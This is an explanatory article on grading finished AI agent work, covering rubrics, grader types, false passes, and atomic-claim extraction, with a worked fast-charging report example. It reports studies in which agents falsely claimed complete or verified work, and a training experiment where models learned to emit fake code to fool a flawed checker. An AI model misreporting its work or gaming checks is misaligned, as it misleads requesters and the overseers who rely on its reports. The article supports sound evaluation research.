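# Grading finished AI agent work: claims, evidence and pass/fail verdicts

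## What is graded, who grades it and what the verdict is for

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to search the web, open and write files, run code or change records in a database. Grading is deciding whether the agent's finished result is what the requester asked for. Developers grade an agent's code before they merge it, and companies grade an agent's report before they pass it on. AI laboratories grade results in bulk to rank their models and guide the training of new ones. Grades can be wrong, and much of the research on grading examines how often this happens and whether the grades are too lenient or too harsh.

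Suppose someone asks an agent for a one-page report on the economics of public fast-charging stations for electric cars, with a source for every figure. The agent returns a tidy page with six footnotes and says it has checked every figure. The person has not yet opened the sources and did not watch the agent work, so they have only the agent's word that the figures are correct.

The request is the *brief*, and the page is the *deliverable*, the finished output that the agent hands over. Under another brief, the deliverable could be a code change, a spreadsheet or a folder of files. The *transcript* is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and what each tool returned. A *self-report* is a statement by the agent about its own work, such as "I have checked every figure". A *criterion* is one requirement that a grader can judge met or not met, for instance that the report names the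 level of use at which a station breaks even. A *rubric* is the full list of criteria, with any weights and instructions to the grader. The *verdict* is the recorded decision on a criterion or on the whole deliverable, with its reasons and evidence.

Agents' self-reports are poor evidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

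In a controlled test, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By that lenient measure, agents still left files untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Reports from 80.4% of those incomplete runs were misleading, with 409 claiming a complete review and another 213 not disclosing the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. All five scenarios were file reviews, which give an agent many chances to skip something, so the percentages may not apply to a one-page report.

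### Output, state and path

A grader can judge the final output, the state the agent left behind, or the path it took. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes them with the example of a flight booking. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the grader has to check the database to know whether a reservation exists.

A grader can check most of what a reader of the charging report cares about from the report and its sources: whether the figures are right, whether the required topics are covered and whether the citations support the claims. But the report does not show how the agent produced it. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office and technical work, gives the example of CRMArena, a benchmark in which agents query a customer database but are scored only on the answer they submit, so a correct answer does not show that the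 queries behind it were correct.

State means the condition of the files, databases and running services when the agent stops. Inspecting it shows whether an action took effect and whether anything changed that shouldn't have. WorkBench, another benchmark in the same survey, compares five test databases with their expected contents and counts the mismatches as side effects. This kind of check conveniently accepts any route to the right end state, but it misses damage outside what it compares.

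The transcript records the agent's path, which can show whether the agent broke a rule and whether its self-report is true. For example, "I have checked every figure" is a claim about the path, so it could be false even if the page is flawless. Smyth and colleagues tested such claims against the tool calls, without needing to judge whether the delivered work was correct.

Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took. It found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not anticipate. The advice holds when the path is only a proxy for quality. When the brief itself restricts the method ("read every file", "do not contact the customer"), the path is part of what the requester asked for and should be graded too. ToolSandbox, also in the survey by Xu and colleagues, defines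 such restrictions in advance as milestones the agent must reach and "minefields" it must avoid, and hitting one minefield brings the score to zero.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it can inspect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Program, such as a test suite | Files, database records and the results of running code, but only for conditions someone wrote down | Effort to write; very little per run |
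| Human expert | Anything, given access and time | Hours of skilled work, and more hours to settle disagreements |
| Model judge | The text in its prompt, plus what the model learned in training | A model call per verdict, and calibration against human graders |
| Agent judge | Whatever its tools can reach: files, web pages, code it runs | Many model calls, longer waits, and the risks of giving a model tools |

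On the charging report, a program could fetch all six cited pages and search each one for the quoted sentence, but it could not tell whether the sentence supports the claim. A model judge could compare that sentence with the claim, but only if someone had pasted the source into its prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the model judge as a function, *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the work under judgment, *C* is the material supplied with it and *ŷ* is the verdict. The verdict can draw only on *x*, *C* and the model's own knowledge. It therefore has no sound basis when it depends on a state that the text does not record, such as whether the code runs, or on a fact outside the model's knowledge, such as whether a dosage is still the recommended one.

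An agent judge fills such gaps itself. It takes an action, such as opening a file or fetching a page, adds the result to what it has found, and repeats until it has enough for a verdict. The survey's definition requires at least one step to obtain evidence, verify a particular point or reassess a judgment in light of another check. Several models that each give an overall score and then vote do not qualify.

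*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, measured the time and cost of three of the four kinds of grader. Each graded the output of three coding agents on 55 software tasks with 365 requirements. Three human experts needed 86.5 hours, including 28.5 spent debating to reach a consensus. The agent judge took 118 minutes and cost $30.58, while the model judge took 11 minutes and cost $29.63. The study puts the human cost at $1,297.50, but this assumes experts earn $15 an hour, so the real gap was surely wider. The two automated graders cost nearly the same only because the agent judge picked out the relevant files, while the model judge had to read much more text.

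The agent judge also agreed with the human consensus more often than the model judge did. But tools do not always improve a verdict. You and colleagues compared judges on three benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two supplied answers, and found no uniform advantage for the agentic ones. On one of these, JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best non-agentic model 67.7%. These benchmarks give the judge nearly everything it needs, so tools have little to fetch, and the results are limited evidence about grading a report whose sources are on the web. However, the survey also lists ways tools can add errors: an agent judge can retrieve weak evidence, misread a tool's result, or obey an instruction that someone planted in a page it opened.

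In practice graders work in combination. Anthropic recommends programs where possible, models where the task needs flexibility, and people mainly to validate the rest.

These methods are recent. In 2023, FActScore introduced a way to score generated text claim by claim against a chosen source of knowledge. That same year, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and G-Eval established language models as judges of other models' answers. Zhuge and colleagues named the agent judge in 2024. In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to long professional assignments, which graders often score by rubric. In BankerToolBench, for example, an agent judge with the same tools as the graded agent scores financial models, presentations and memoranda against weighted criteria.

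### What makes a grader independent

Asking the agent to check its own charging report again works poorly. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a worked example for developers on Anthropic's platform, explains that an agent grading its own work will report a pass whenever it believes it passed. It will not go back to a page it has already cited, or notice that the quotation it remembers differs slightly from the one on the page.

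Anthropic's grader works in a separate context from the agent that wrote the file. A model's context is the text it can read when it produces an answer. The writing agent's context is full of its own reasoning, so the grader starts with an empty one and receives only the rubric and the finished file. *Define outcomes*, Anthropic's documentation for this feature, explains that the separation is meant to keep the main agent's implementation choices from influencing the grader.

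An independent grader must also have nothing to gain from passing the work. Smyth and colleagues point to research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, can make models favour completing a task over being honest about it. A grader rewarded for passing more work would have a similar incentive, as would a person whose bonus depends on the project shipping.

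The last requirement is that the grader obtain evidence itself. Nowicki and Bhat gave an agent a brief almost identical to the charging-station one, with seven required topics, and told the grader to fetch every cited page, search it for the quoted words and judge whether they supported the claim. The grader failed the first draft because it gave no figure for demand charges (the fees a utility bills for peak power) and cited a news article for a charging company's net loss. The agent replaced the article with a document from the US securities regulator's website. The grader opened it, recognised an earnings press release and failed the report again, since the rubric required the annual or quarterly report itself. The third version passed. The process took just under 13 minutes. This is a single demonstration by the vendor, but it shows how opening a source can help a grader catch a citation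 that doesn't meet the rubric.

The grader in that demonstration ran on the same model as the writer. A fresh context removes the writer's reasoning but not the model's blind spots, so the grader is likely to share any mistaken beliefs the writer has from training. Fetched evidence is better protection against those mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives some judges the full transcript, others the transcript without the closing message, and others only the user's requests and the tool outputs. This design can measure how much judges rely on the agent's own claims.

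### What the verdict is for, and what a wrong one costs

Verdicts are mainly used to calculate benchmark scores, provide rewards in training, decide whether an agent must revise its work, and settle whether a client accepts it. A wrong verdict is either a *false pass*, given to work that does not meet the requirement, or a *false fail*, given to work that does. For example, one criterion from the charging report requires the company's net loss to come from its annual or quarterly report. A grader gives a false pass if it accepts the press release as the source, and a false fail if it rejects the correct document because the website blocks automated visitors. How much harm each error does depends on how the verdict is used.

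In a revision loop, wrongly failing the work usually does less harm than wrongly passing it. Nowicki and Bhat write that a grader that is too strict causes an extra loop, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version still in place. A false fail can do more harm when the writer cannot fix the cause, such as a website that blocks the grader. The writer may then use up all its permitted attempts or replace a good source with a worse one that loads. Still, accepting some false fails seems worthwhile on average. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 points in the company's own tests.

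For a client, the verdict decides whether to use the work and pay for it. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) imitates this decision with freelance projects. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI deliverable at least as good as the human one. A false fail means paying for sound work twice. The harm from a false pass depends on what the client does next. In the demonstration, the press release and the official filing gave the same net loss, $126.7 million, so a lenient grader would have done no harm. Had the numbers differed, the client might have based an investment decision on the wrong one. Even errors that users catch take effort to undo. Yang and colleagues traced cases in which a developer challenged a false report, and counted an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of agent time, excluding the pauses before each user reply.

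A single wrong verdict changes a benchmark score by only one task, so repeated errors do more damage. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one fault was a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a move to less restrictive agent software, but it does not say how much of the rise came from the grading alone. A repeated error can also reverse a comparison between models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required agents to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

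The two errors differ most in training, because a model learns to do whatever is rewarded. Enough false fails would teach the report-writing agent to avoid websites that block the grader, which is a minor problem, but enough false passes would teach it to keep citing press releases. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both effects on arithmetic problems by building errors into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually became about as accurate as with a perfect checker, but took longer. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake code with invented results, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

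In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) see the same pattern across 58 studies: random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a model can learn to trigger may halt its progress or destroy what it had learned. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and code, so applying it to written reports is an inference. If the pattern holds for reports, a grader good enough to rank finished ones may still be unsafe as a source of training rewards.

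## Turning the brief into criteria that can be checked

The charging brief asked the agent to cover seven topics, including demand charges. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a draft covers demand charges. One might accept a paragraph that calls them a serious cost, while the other expects to learn how serious. Someone has to settle such questions before grading starts, usually by turning each request into one or more yes-or-no criteria.

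Nowicki and Bhat contrast two ways of wording the same criterion, here slightly adapted:

- Weak: "The brief covers demand charges."
- Better: "The section on demand charges gives a figure in dollars per kilowatt, or a percentage of operating cost."

A grader can mark the weak criterion as met after skimming the page and finding a paragraph on the subject. According to Nowicki and Bhat, graders approve everything by default, so most first drafts pass under wording like this and the agent never revises them. To mark the better criterion as met, the grader has to find a number, and anyone who doubts the verdict can look for it too.

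A criterion works best with a single condition. If it requires a correct figure from an official source, and the figure is correct but comes from a newspaper, the grader can't answer yes, but if it answers no, the agent won't know which half it failed. The criterion should also state what the grader must have found before it may answer yes, such as a page it has opened, a spreadsheet formula it has traced, or a line number in a code file. Nowicki and Bhat advise describing the proof and leaving the method to the grader. If a rubric prescribes a command that isn't installed, the check never runs, and nobody may notice.

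Words such as "current" and "most recent" need a reference date or a named source. Without one, the right answer can change between the day someone writes the rubric and the day a grader applies it.

The rubric as a whole also needs a list of things to ignore. Nowicki and Bhat warn that without one, the grader spends effort on style, problems that existed before the agent started and work nobody requested. For a code change, the list might include formatting and old bugs in files the agent did not touch. Even with such rules, some criteria turn out to be unusable. RuVerBench, a test set for graders, leaves out about 6% of the criteria collected for it because they were ambiguous or unverifiable.

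Some rubrics allow "partly met" as a third answer. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this scheme with yes/no grading on reports from three commercial research agents. Agreement between three model judges and nine human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no answers and from 0.53 to 0.57 with the third option. Part of that gap exists because three options leave more room to disagree than two. Still, a "partly met" that people and models apply differently is a weak basis for accepting or rejecting work. Splitting the criterion into separate yes/no questions usually gives the same information more reliably.

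### Anthropic's fast-charging example

Nowicki and Bhat wrote their example for Outcomes, a feature of Anthropic's platform for running agents. The developer supplies a description of the deliverable, which the writing agent reads, and a rubric, which the grader reads. After each draft, the platform starts a new grader, which gives a verdict on every criterion and explains any failure. The writer then revises, and the process repeats until the work passes or reaches the maximum number of rounds, which is three by default and was five in the demonstration. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a similar loop, but its grader reviews the transcript and so, unlike Anthropic's, can see what the writing agent said about its own work.

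The task named each of its seven topics in a few words, and the rubric said what would count as covering them.

| Topic in the task | What the rubric required | Draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital cost | A dollar range for the installed cost of a charging stall or station | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Demand charges | Dollars per kilowatt, or a percentage of operating cost | Not met | Met | Met |
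| 3. Break-even use | A threshold, as a percentage or in kilowatt-hours per day | Met | Met | Met |
| 4. Subsidies | At least one public funding programme, by name | Met | Met | Met |
| 5. A named operator | Net income or loss from its most recent 10-K or 10-Q, with a citation to the filing itself | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 6. A sceptical source | A cited source arguing that the economics are unfavourable | Met | Met | Met |
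| 7. Hardware versus installation | A breakdown or ratio of the two costs | Met | Met | Met |

A 10-K is the annual report that a listed US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a 10-Q is the quarterly one. For item 5 the rubric also required a figure calculated under standard US accounting rules and a link to the SEC's website, sec.gov. It ruled out press releases, recaps of earnings calls and news articles.

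The writer had to support its brief with at most six sources and give a short quotation from each. The grader then made three checks on every citation:

- The page opens directly. A page behind a login, a paywall or a block on automated visitors fails, and the grader may not use a copy elsewhere or a search snippet instead.
- The quoted words appear on the page exactly, apart from the style of quotation marks.
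- The quoted passage supports the claim it accompanies.

Nowicki and Bhat explain that without the rule against copies, a writer could replace a dead link with a page copied from the original, and the grader would pass it.

The grader passed all six citations on all three checks in every round, so both rejections came from the coverage list. The first draft cited a news article for the net loss of EVgo, the charging company. The article was live, the quotation was exact and the passage supported the claim, but it failed item 5 only because it was the wrong kind of source.

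The press release in the first revision was on sec.gov as an exhibit to an 8-K, a form that companies use to announce events, so it would have met a criterion that required only a link to sec.gov. Such an exhibit also differs formally from a 10-K. EVgo's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2026), which announced a later set of results, states that the attached press release is "furnished" and not deemed "filed".

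The second revision, which passed, cited the income statement from EVgo's 10-K.

### Testing the final pass

Item 5 required the operator's most recent 10-K or 10-Q. The figure that passed was EVgo's net loss for 2024, although the log shows that the run started at 01:10 UTC on 6 May 2026 (the evening of 5 May in New York).

By then EVgo had filed newer reports. Its *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), which covers 2025, has a filing date of 9 March 2026, and Intrinsic Alpha's *EVgo, Inc*, a list of the company's SEC filings, gives the same date. EVgo's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026. MarketBeat's *EVgo (EVGO) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) lists the 10-Q at 6:07 a.m. on 5 May. If that is a US time, the report came out more than twelve hours before the run. Anthropic dates the demonstration to 3 May, before the quarterly report came out, but the 2025 annual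 report had already been available for nearly eight weeks.

"Most recent 10-K or 10-Q" could mean the latest annual report, the latest quarterly report or whichever was more recent. The annual report for 2024 was none of these, so the final verdict was a false pass.

The error also meant that a reader who took the brief's figure as current would overstate EVgo's latest annual loss by about a third, since the company reported a net loss of $126.7 million for 2024 and $95.4 million for 2025. Enforcing the date would have changed the figure by $31 million, while replacing the press release with the 10-K took a full round of revision and left it the same.

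The first draft used a net loss from the first quarter of 2024, more than two years old, but the grader objected only to the news article. It missed the date problem in all three rounds, and none of its explanations mentions the words "most recent". The log does not show why, but the wording of item 5 probably contributed because it combines several conditions. The final explanation confirms the accounting basis, the operator and the type of document, but doesn't mention the date. The rubric also required the grader to open the cited pages, but it needed a list of EVgo's filings as well, because a cited page cannot show whether the company has since filed something newer.

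Another fault in the last citation is that it quotes only the heading of the income statement, which gives the reporting periods but no loss. The figure is correct for 2024, but the quotation does not support it, so the grader should have failed the citation on its third check. The heading includes the date December 31, 2024, so the grader could have seen how old the figure was.

A repaired item 5 could read:

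- 5a. The brief gives the net income or loss of one named public charging operator, calculated under standard US accounting rules.
- 5b. The cited document is a 10-K on sec.gov. Exhibits to an 8-K do not count.
- 5c. The operator had filed no later 10-K by 5 May 2026. Proof: the operator's list of filings, with dates.
- 5d. The quoted passage contains the figure.

This version also specifies the filing to use, which the original left open. EVgo's latest quarterly loss was $37.0 million, so under the original wording one brief could give that figure, another could give $95.4 million, and both would pass. Asking for only the 10-K makes the answer predictable, though the figure is slightly older. A requester who cares more about the latest quarter should ask for the 10-Q.

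### Who writes the criteria

For a single brief, the requester can write the rubric, perhaps with help from a model. Benchmarks need thousands of criteria, and their builders have divided the work between people and models in different ways.

Sharma and colleagues used only people to write and check the rubrics in ResearchRubrics, which has 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests on subjects from business planning to consumer questions. One person drafted a request and its rubric, a second reviewed them and worked with the first until both approved, and a third made an independent final check. The team calls these people experts, meaning that they had a strong science or technology background and were good at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists in them.

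Their rubrics go beyond the wording of the request. Some criteria cover implicit requirements, the points that an informed reader would expect without asking. An explanation of a medical treatment, for example, should mention side effects. Others are negative criteria, which describe an error or a digression and lower the score when the report contains it. Each criterion has a weight *w* between −5 and 5, and those at 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory. The grader's answer *m* is 1 for met, 0 for not met and 0.5 for partly met. The score is

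*S* = (sum of *w* × *m* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

Suppose the charging rubric gave item 5 a weight of 5 and the other six items 3 each. The positive weights would add up to 23, and a brief that failed only item 5 would score 18/23, or 78%. If a negative criterion took off 4 points for presenting an old figure as current, the score would drop to 14/23, or 61%. A client couldn't tell from either score that the brief had failed a mandatory requirement. Sharma and colleagues similarly point out that a score of 60% may mean dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish. The client therefore needs a separate rule for accepting the work, such as "fail if any mandatory criterion fails".

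The best of the three agents tested in 2025 scored 67.7%. Between 45% and 50% of failures came from either implicit requirements or the need to combine information from several sources. A rubric that only restated the requests would have missed many of these failures.

DeepResearch Bench II relies more on automation. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent tested on this benchmark, it has 132 tasks, split evenly between two languages, and 9,430 criteria. The criteria cover recall of the necessary information, analysis and presentation. The builders extracted them automatically, put them through self-evaluation and revised them by hand. Experts then spent more than 400 hours reviewing them.

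Expert review for DeepResearch Bench II took about two and a half minutes per criterion. ResearchRubrics reports more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or about 65 minutes per criterion, though that total also includes writing the requests. DeepResearch Bench II has about 71 criteria per task and ResearchRubrics about 26, so automation produced a longer list with much less human time spent on each criterion.

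Sharma and colleagues avoided having models draft criteria because reviewers may anchor on a draft, correcting it without looking for missing criteria. They did not measure this effect in their main experiments, but they tested what happens when a model rewrites finished criteria. Adding short examples to the human-written criteria raised yes/no agreement between model judges and people by one to three points out of 100. When a model then expanded the criteria with further qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points. They suggest that the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. This is a good reason to check a model's edits, but it does not show that a model's first draft is worse than a person's.

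A trained model may write better criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a rubric for each request and used the rubrics to reward a research agent. The agent did better with these rubrics than with rubrics from GPT-5 or a general rubric written by people. The comparison did not include rubrics that people write for each request, the method Sharma and colleagues used. The test is also partly circular because it measured success on the original DeepResearch Bench, where a model generates the criteria too, according to *DEER* (2025).

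Criteria can also come from a good existing answer. Nowicki and Bhat suggest giving a model an example of the desired document, asking what makes it good and turning the analysis into criteria. They say this reliably works better than writing criteria from scratch, though they give no figures. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ResearchQA applies a similar idea to 21,400 questions. It combines criteria from expert survey papers, criteria from a model's own knowledge and checks on citations, at about 7.5 per question. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use Wikipedia to derive 44,102 criteria for 144 cases, about 306 per case. Each criterion corresponds to one relation in a tree of facts, which lets them measure how many directions a report covers and how deeply it follows each one.

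Criteria derived from an existing answer can reward resemblance to that answer. If the model report on fast charging discussed only EVgo, a careless rubric might require EVgo by name and fail an equally good report about another operator. Whoever derives the criteria has to separate what any good answer needs from the details specific to this one.

### Why the criteria come before the output

The person who writes the rubric should finish it before seeing the work it will grade. Readers of a fluent report can come to believe that whatever it left out was unimportant. When several agents compete, criteria written after reading one agent's report tend to favour the choices that agent made. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) followed this order. A consultant with more than 15 years of experience reviewed the draft rating scheme for gaps and overlaps, and also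 checked the prompts, the traps hidden in them and the automated checks before any annotation began.

Many benchmarks also hide the rubric from the agent. In the LongCat tests, for example, the agent received only the task, and the evaluators kept the rubrics and reference texts for scoring. This makes sense when the benchmark is testing whether an agent can work out what a good answer needs. A client has less reason to hide the rubric. Nowicki and Bhat say that showing it to the writer helps the writer target the criteria, although someone else still has to grade the result.

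Fixing criteria in advance has a drawback, because some faults, such as the missing date in item 5, appear only when a grader applies the criteria. A sensible compromise is to try the rubric on a few practice outputs, including one with a known defect, and then freeze it. If a fault appears later, the owner can correct the criterion and regrade every deliverable under the new wording. Changing it for only one deliverable would make the results impossible to compare.

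### What nobody thought to list

A rubric covers only what its author thought of, so a deliverable can meet every criterion and still be unsatisfactory. In the charging example, the writer's instructions described its job as producing one-page briefs, but the last length in the log is 7,989 characters, which would fill about two printed pages. No criterion mentioned length, so the grader had no reason to object.

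Another gap is that the grader checked every citation but not whether every important figure had one. None of the six final quotations contains the demand charge of $20 per kilowatt or the break-even threshold of 20%. Both may be correct, and in the first round the grader noticed the $20 figure in a footnote to one of the sources. But a brief with an invented number in either place could still have passed, as long as its six quotations were sound.

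A longer list helps if it comes from varied material. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects the kinds of analysis that recur across expert reports on different subjects and uses them to identify which analyses a new report lacks. It combines several reference reports, following experiments with the choice of report. It treats the validity of arguments as a separate question because its general rules for judging validity needed further validation. A checklist of this kind can show that a report has no section on risks, but not whether an existing section is well reasoned.

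Each added criterion takes time to write and check, and long lists can favour long reports. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports from two of their three agents tended to score somewhat higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. They think this is mostly because longer reports contain more of the required information, but they could not rule out a bias towards length. Negative criteria for padding and irrelevant material counter such a bias only if whoever wrote them foresaw the particular kind of padding.

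One way to catch requirements missing from the list is to have the grader work through it and then make an overall judgment, answering a question such as "Would the requester accept this as it stands?" A requester who expected one page would probably notice two, even if the list didn't mention length. GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, relies mainly on overall judgment. Its graders compare two deliverables side by side without knowing who made them, and use a detailed rubric only as a guide.

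An overall judgment brings back the vagueness that the criteria were meant to remove. Graders may again be swayed by a report's fluency or length, and two graders may disagree for reasons that neither can identify. It is safer to require a specific reason for the overall judgment and to record it separately from the criteria, because averaging the two would hide any disagreement. If the work passes on the criteria but fails on the overall judgment, a person can then read the reason and decide.

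Another reply is to have the grader criticise the rubric as well as the work. It would report criteria it could not apply, ambiguous conditions and defects that no criterion covered. On the charging brief, such a grader might have pointed out that "most recent" had no date and that several figures had no supporting quotation. The grader should send these comments to the rubric's owner and keep applying the current criteria, because a grader that could rewrite the rubric during grading could also drop any requirement the work failed to meet.

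Neither reply guarantees that the grader will notice the gap. In the charging example, the grader missed a condition written in the rubric, so it could easily miss an unwritten one.

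## Extracting the claims from a deliverable

In the charging demonstration, the grader checked six quotations, but the brief also gave figures that weren't in any of them, such as the 20% break-even threshold. To avoid missing such figures, a grader can list everything the deliverable asserts and check each item. Each item is a *claim*, a statement that can be true or false. An *atomic claim* states a single fact that a grader can check on its own.

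Small claims also make verdicts more consistent. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had one language model check encyclopedic answers against Wikipedia and a second regrade samples of 400 items, half of them marked correct. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of atomic claims but on only 82% to 85% of sentences. This is probably because graders differ over whether to pass a sentence that is only partly right.

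### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose a report contains this paragraph about an invented company, with the sentences numbered:

> (1) Fast charging is an exciting business. (2) Northway Charging, which runs 120 stations, lost $14 million in 2024. (3) It paid an average of $18 per kilowatt in demand charges that year and $15 the year before. (4) If those charges fell by a third, a typical Northway station could break even at 15% use. (5) The company's $14 million loss shows how hard the market is.

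1. Select the sentences that assert something checkable. Sentence 1 is an opinion, so the grader leaves it out. Sentence 5 ends in a judgment about the market, but it also states a loss, and the grader keeps that part.
2. Split them into atomic claims. Sentence 2 gives the number of stations and the size of the loss, which may need different evidence. Sentence 4 stays whole, because the 15% figure depends on the condition before it.
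3. Restore missing context. On its own, "$15 the year before" is meaningless. The claim needs the company, the kind of charge, the unit and the year.
4. Remove duplicates. Sentence 5 repeats the loss from sentence 2.
5. Keep a pointer to the place in the text. A merged claim keeps all its pointers, so the writer can correct every copy of a wrong figure.

| Claim | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Northway Charging runs 120 stations. | 2 |
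| Northway Charging lost $14 million in 2024. | 2, 5 |
| Northway Charging paid an average of $18 per kilowatt in demand charges in 2024. | 3 |
| Northway Charging paid an average of $15 per kilowatt in demand charges in 2023. | 3 |
| If Northway Charging's demand charges fell by a third from their 2024 level, a typical station of the company could break even at 15% use. | 4 |

The claim about 120 stations has no date because the paragraph doesn't give one. Adding "in 2024" would be a guess, and if Northway opened 20 of those stations in 2025, the guess would make a true claim false.

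The grader can separately judge the report's reasoning, such as whether one company's loss shows that a whole market is hard. Statements about the agent's own work, such as "I have checked every figure", also belong on a separate list, because no cited page can confirm or refute them. When a sentence has no citation, the grader can use its pointer to look for one nearby.

### What makes a claim usable

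An atomic claim should be indivisible, faithful to the text, verifiable and understandable alone. It is indivisible if no part of it can be false while the rest is true. It is faithful if it keeps the text's meaning and adds nothing. It is verifiable if evidence could settle it, which rules out "an exciting business". It is understandable alone if a grader who has seen nothing else can tell which company, year and unit it refers to.

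*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina et al., 2026) uses a similar list but adds coverage, which means the claims together should include every checkable fact in the text. It also replaces indivisibility with the requirement that a claim be the size the checking model handles best.

Cutting a claim down often makes it harder to understand on its own. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about someone else with that name could seem to confirm the medal. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" avoids the confusion. Adding her date of birth and club would go too far, since few pages mention both and a true claim might then fail because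 no page supports all of it.

Gunjal and Durrett call the right compromise a *molecular fact*. It must mean on its own what the original claim meant in context, and it should add as little as possible to achieve this. Let *E*(*m*) be the set of documents that fully support a rewritten claim *m*. Among the rewrites that preserve the meaning, the best has the largest *E*(*m*).

Nobody can count all those documents, so their method approximates the rule with two prompts. The first asks a model whether it knows of several people or things with the same name and, if so, what kind of detail would distinguish them, such as a profession or a year of birth. The second adds that detail to the claim. The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous. It also relies on the model's knowledge, so it could miss an obscure namesake.

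### How the main methods differ

FActScore, published in 2023, set the pattern for many later methods. It shows a model eight worked examples and has it split a response into atomic claims, which a second step checks against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score is the response's precision:

precision = (number of claims the source supports) ÷ (number of claims extracted).

Averaging precision over many responses gives a score for the model that wrote them. Precision doesn't measure omissions, so a response whose only claim is correct scores 100%. A grader still needs a rubric to identify what is missing.

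Two methods from 2024 changed the extraction step. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It gives the model the three sentences before the target sentence and the one after it as context.

These choices produce very different lists. Magomere and colleagues compared methods on passages each built from two facts. FActScore's prompt produced about 11 claims per passage, while VeriScore's produced between two and three. The small model that ran both prompts may account for part of the excess. Three of the researchers also rated claims from 25 responses without knowing which method had produced the claims. They found FActScore's lists complete but full of overlapping claims, and some claims were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

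*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) examines how large a claim should be. It defines a claim's *atomicity* as log₂ of the number of facts it contains, so one fact has atomicity 0, two facts have 1 and four have 2. Fragments such as "String exists", taken from a claim about a poetry collection called *The String*, have atomicity −1. The researchers measured several checking models' confidence at each claim size. One model was most confident with single facts, and another with four at a time. An automated checker may therefore do better with claims that contain more than one fact.

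The *dynamic decomposition* method learns when to split a claim. It takes one claim at a time and either splits it in two or leaves it as it is, continuing until it leaves every remaining claim unsplit. Training rewards a split when the checker's confidence is higher for the parts than for the whole claim.

The results depended on which system wrote the text. On claims of two or four facts from Perplexity's search assistant, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On similar claims from ChatGPT, the checker was more confident than with FActScore's split in all six comparisons, but less accurate in five of them. A method that rewards confidence can therefore make a checker more confident in wrong verdicts. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a checker that was too weak for the harder ChatGPT claims.

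Magomere and colleagues tried to avoid this by rewarding the quality of the claims as well. Their extractor handles each sentence in a single model call. It finds the checkable part, rewrites it to stand alone using two sentences on either side, notes relationships such as cause, comparison or negation, and then splits the result into separate claims. They trained a small model on examples from a much larger one, then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that led the checker to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of desirable properties.

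The table gives averages over six test sets. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to supported and unsupported texts, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Trained extractor from Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |

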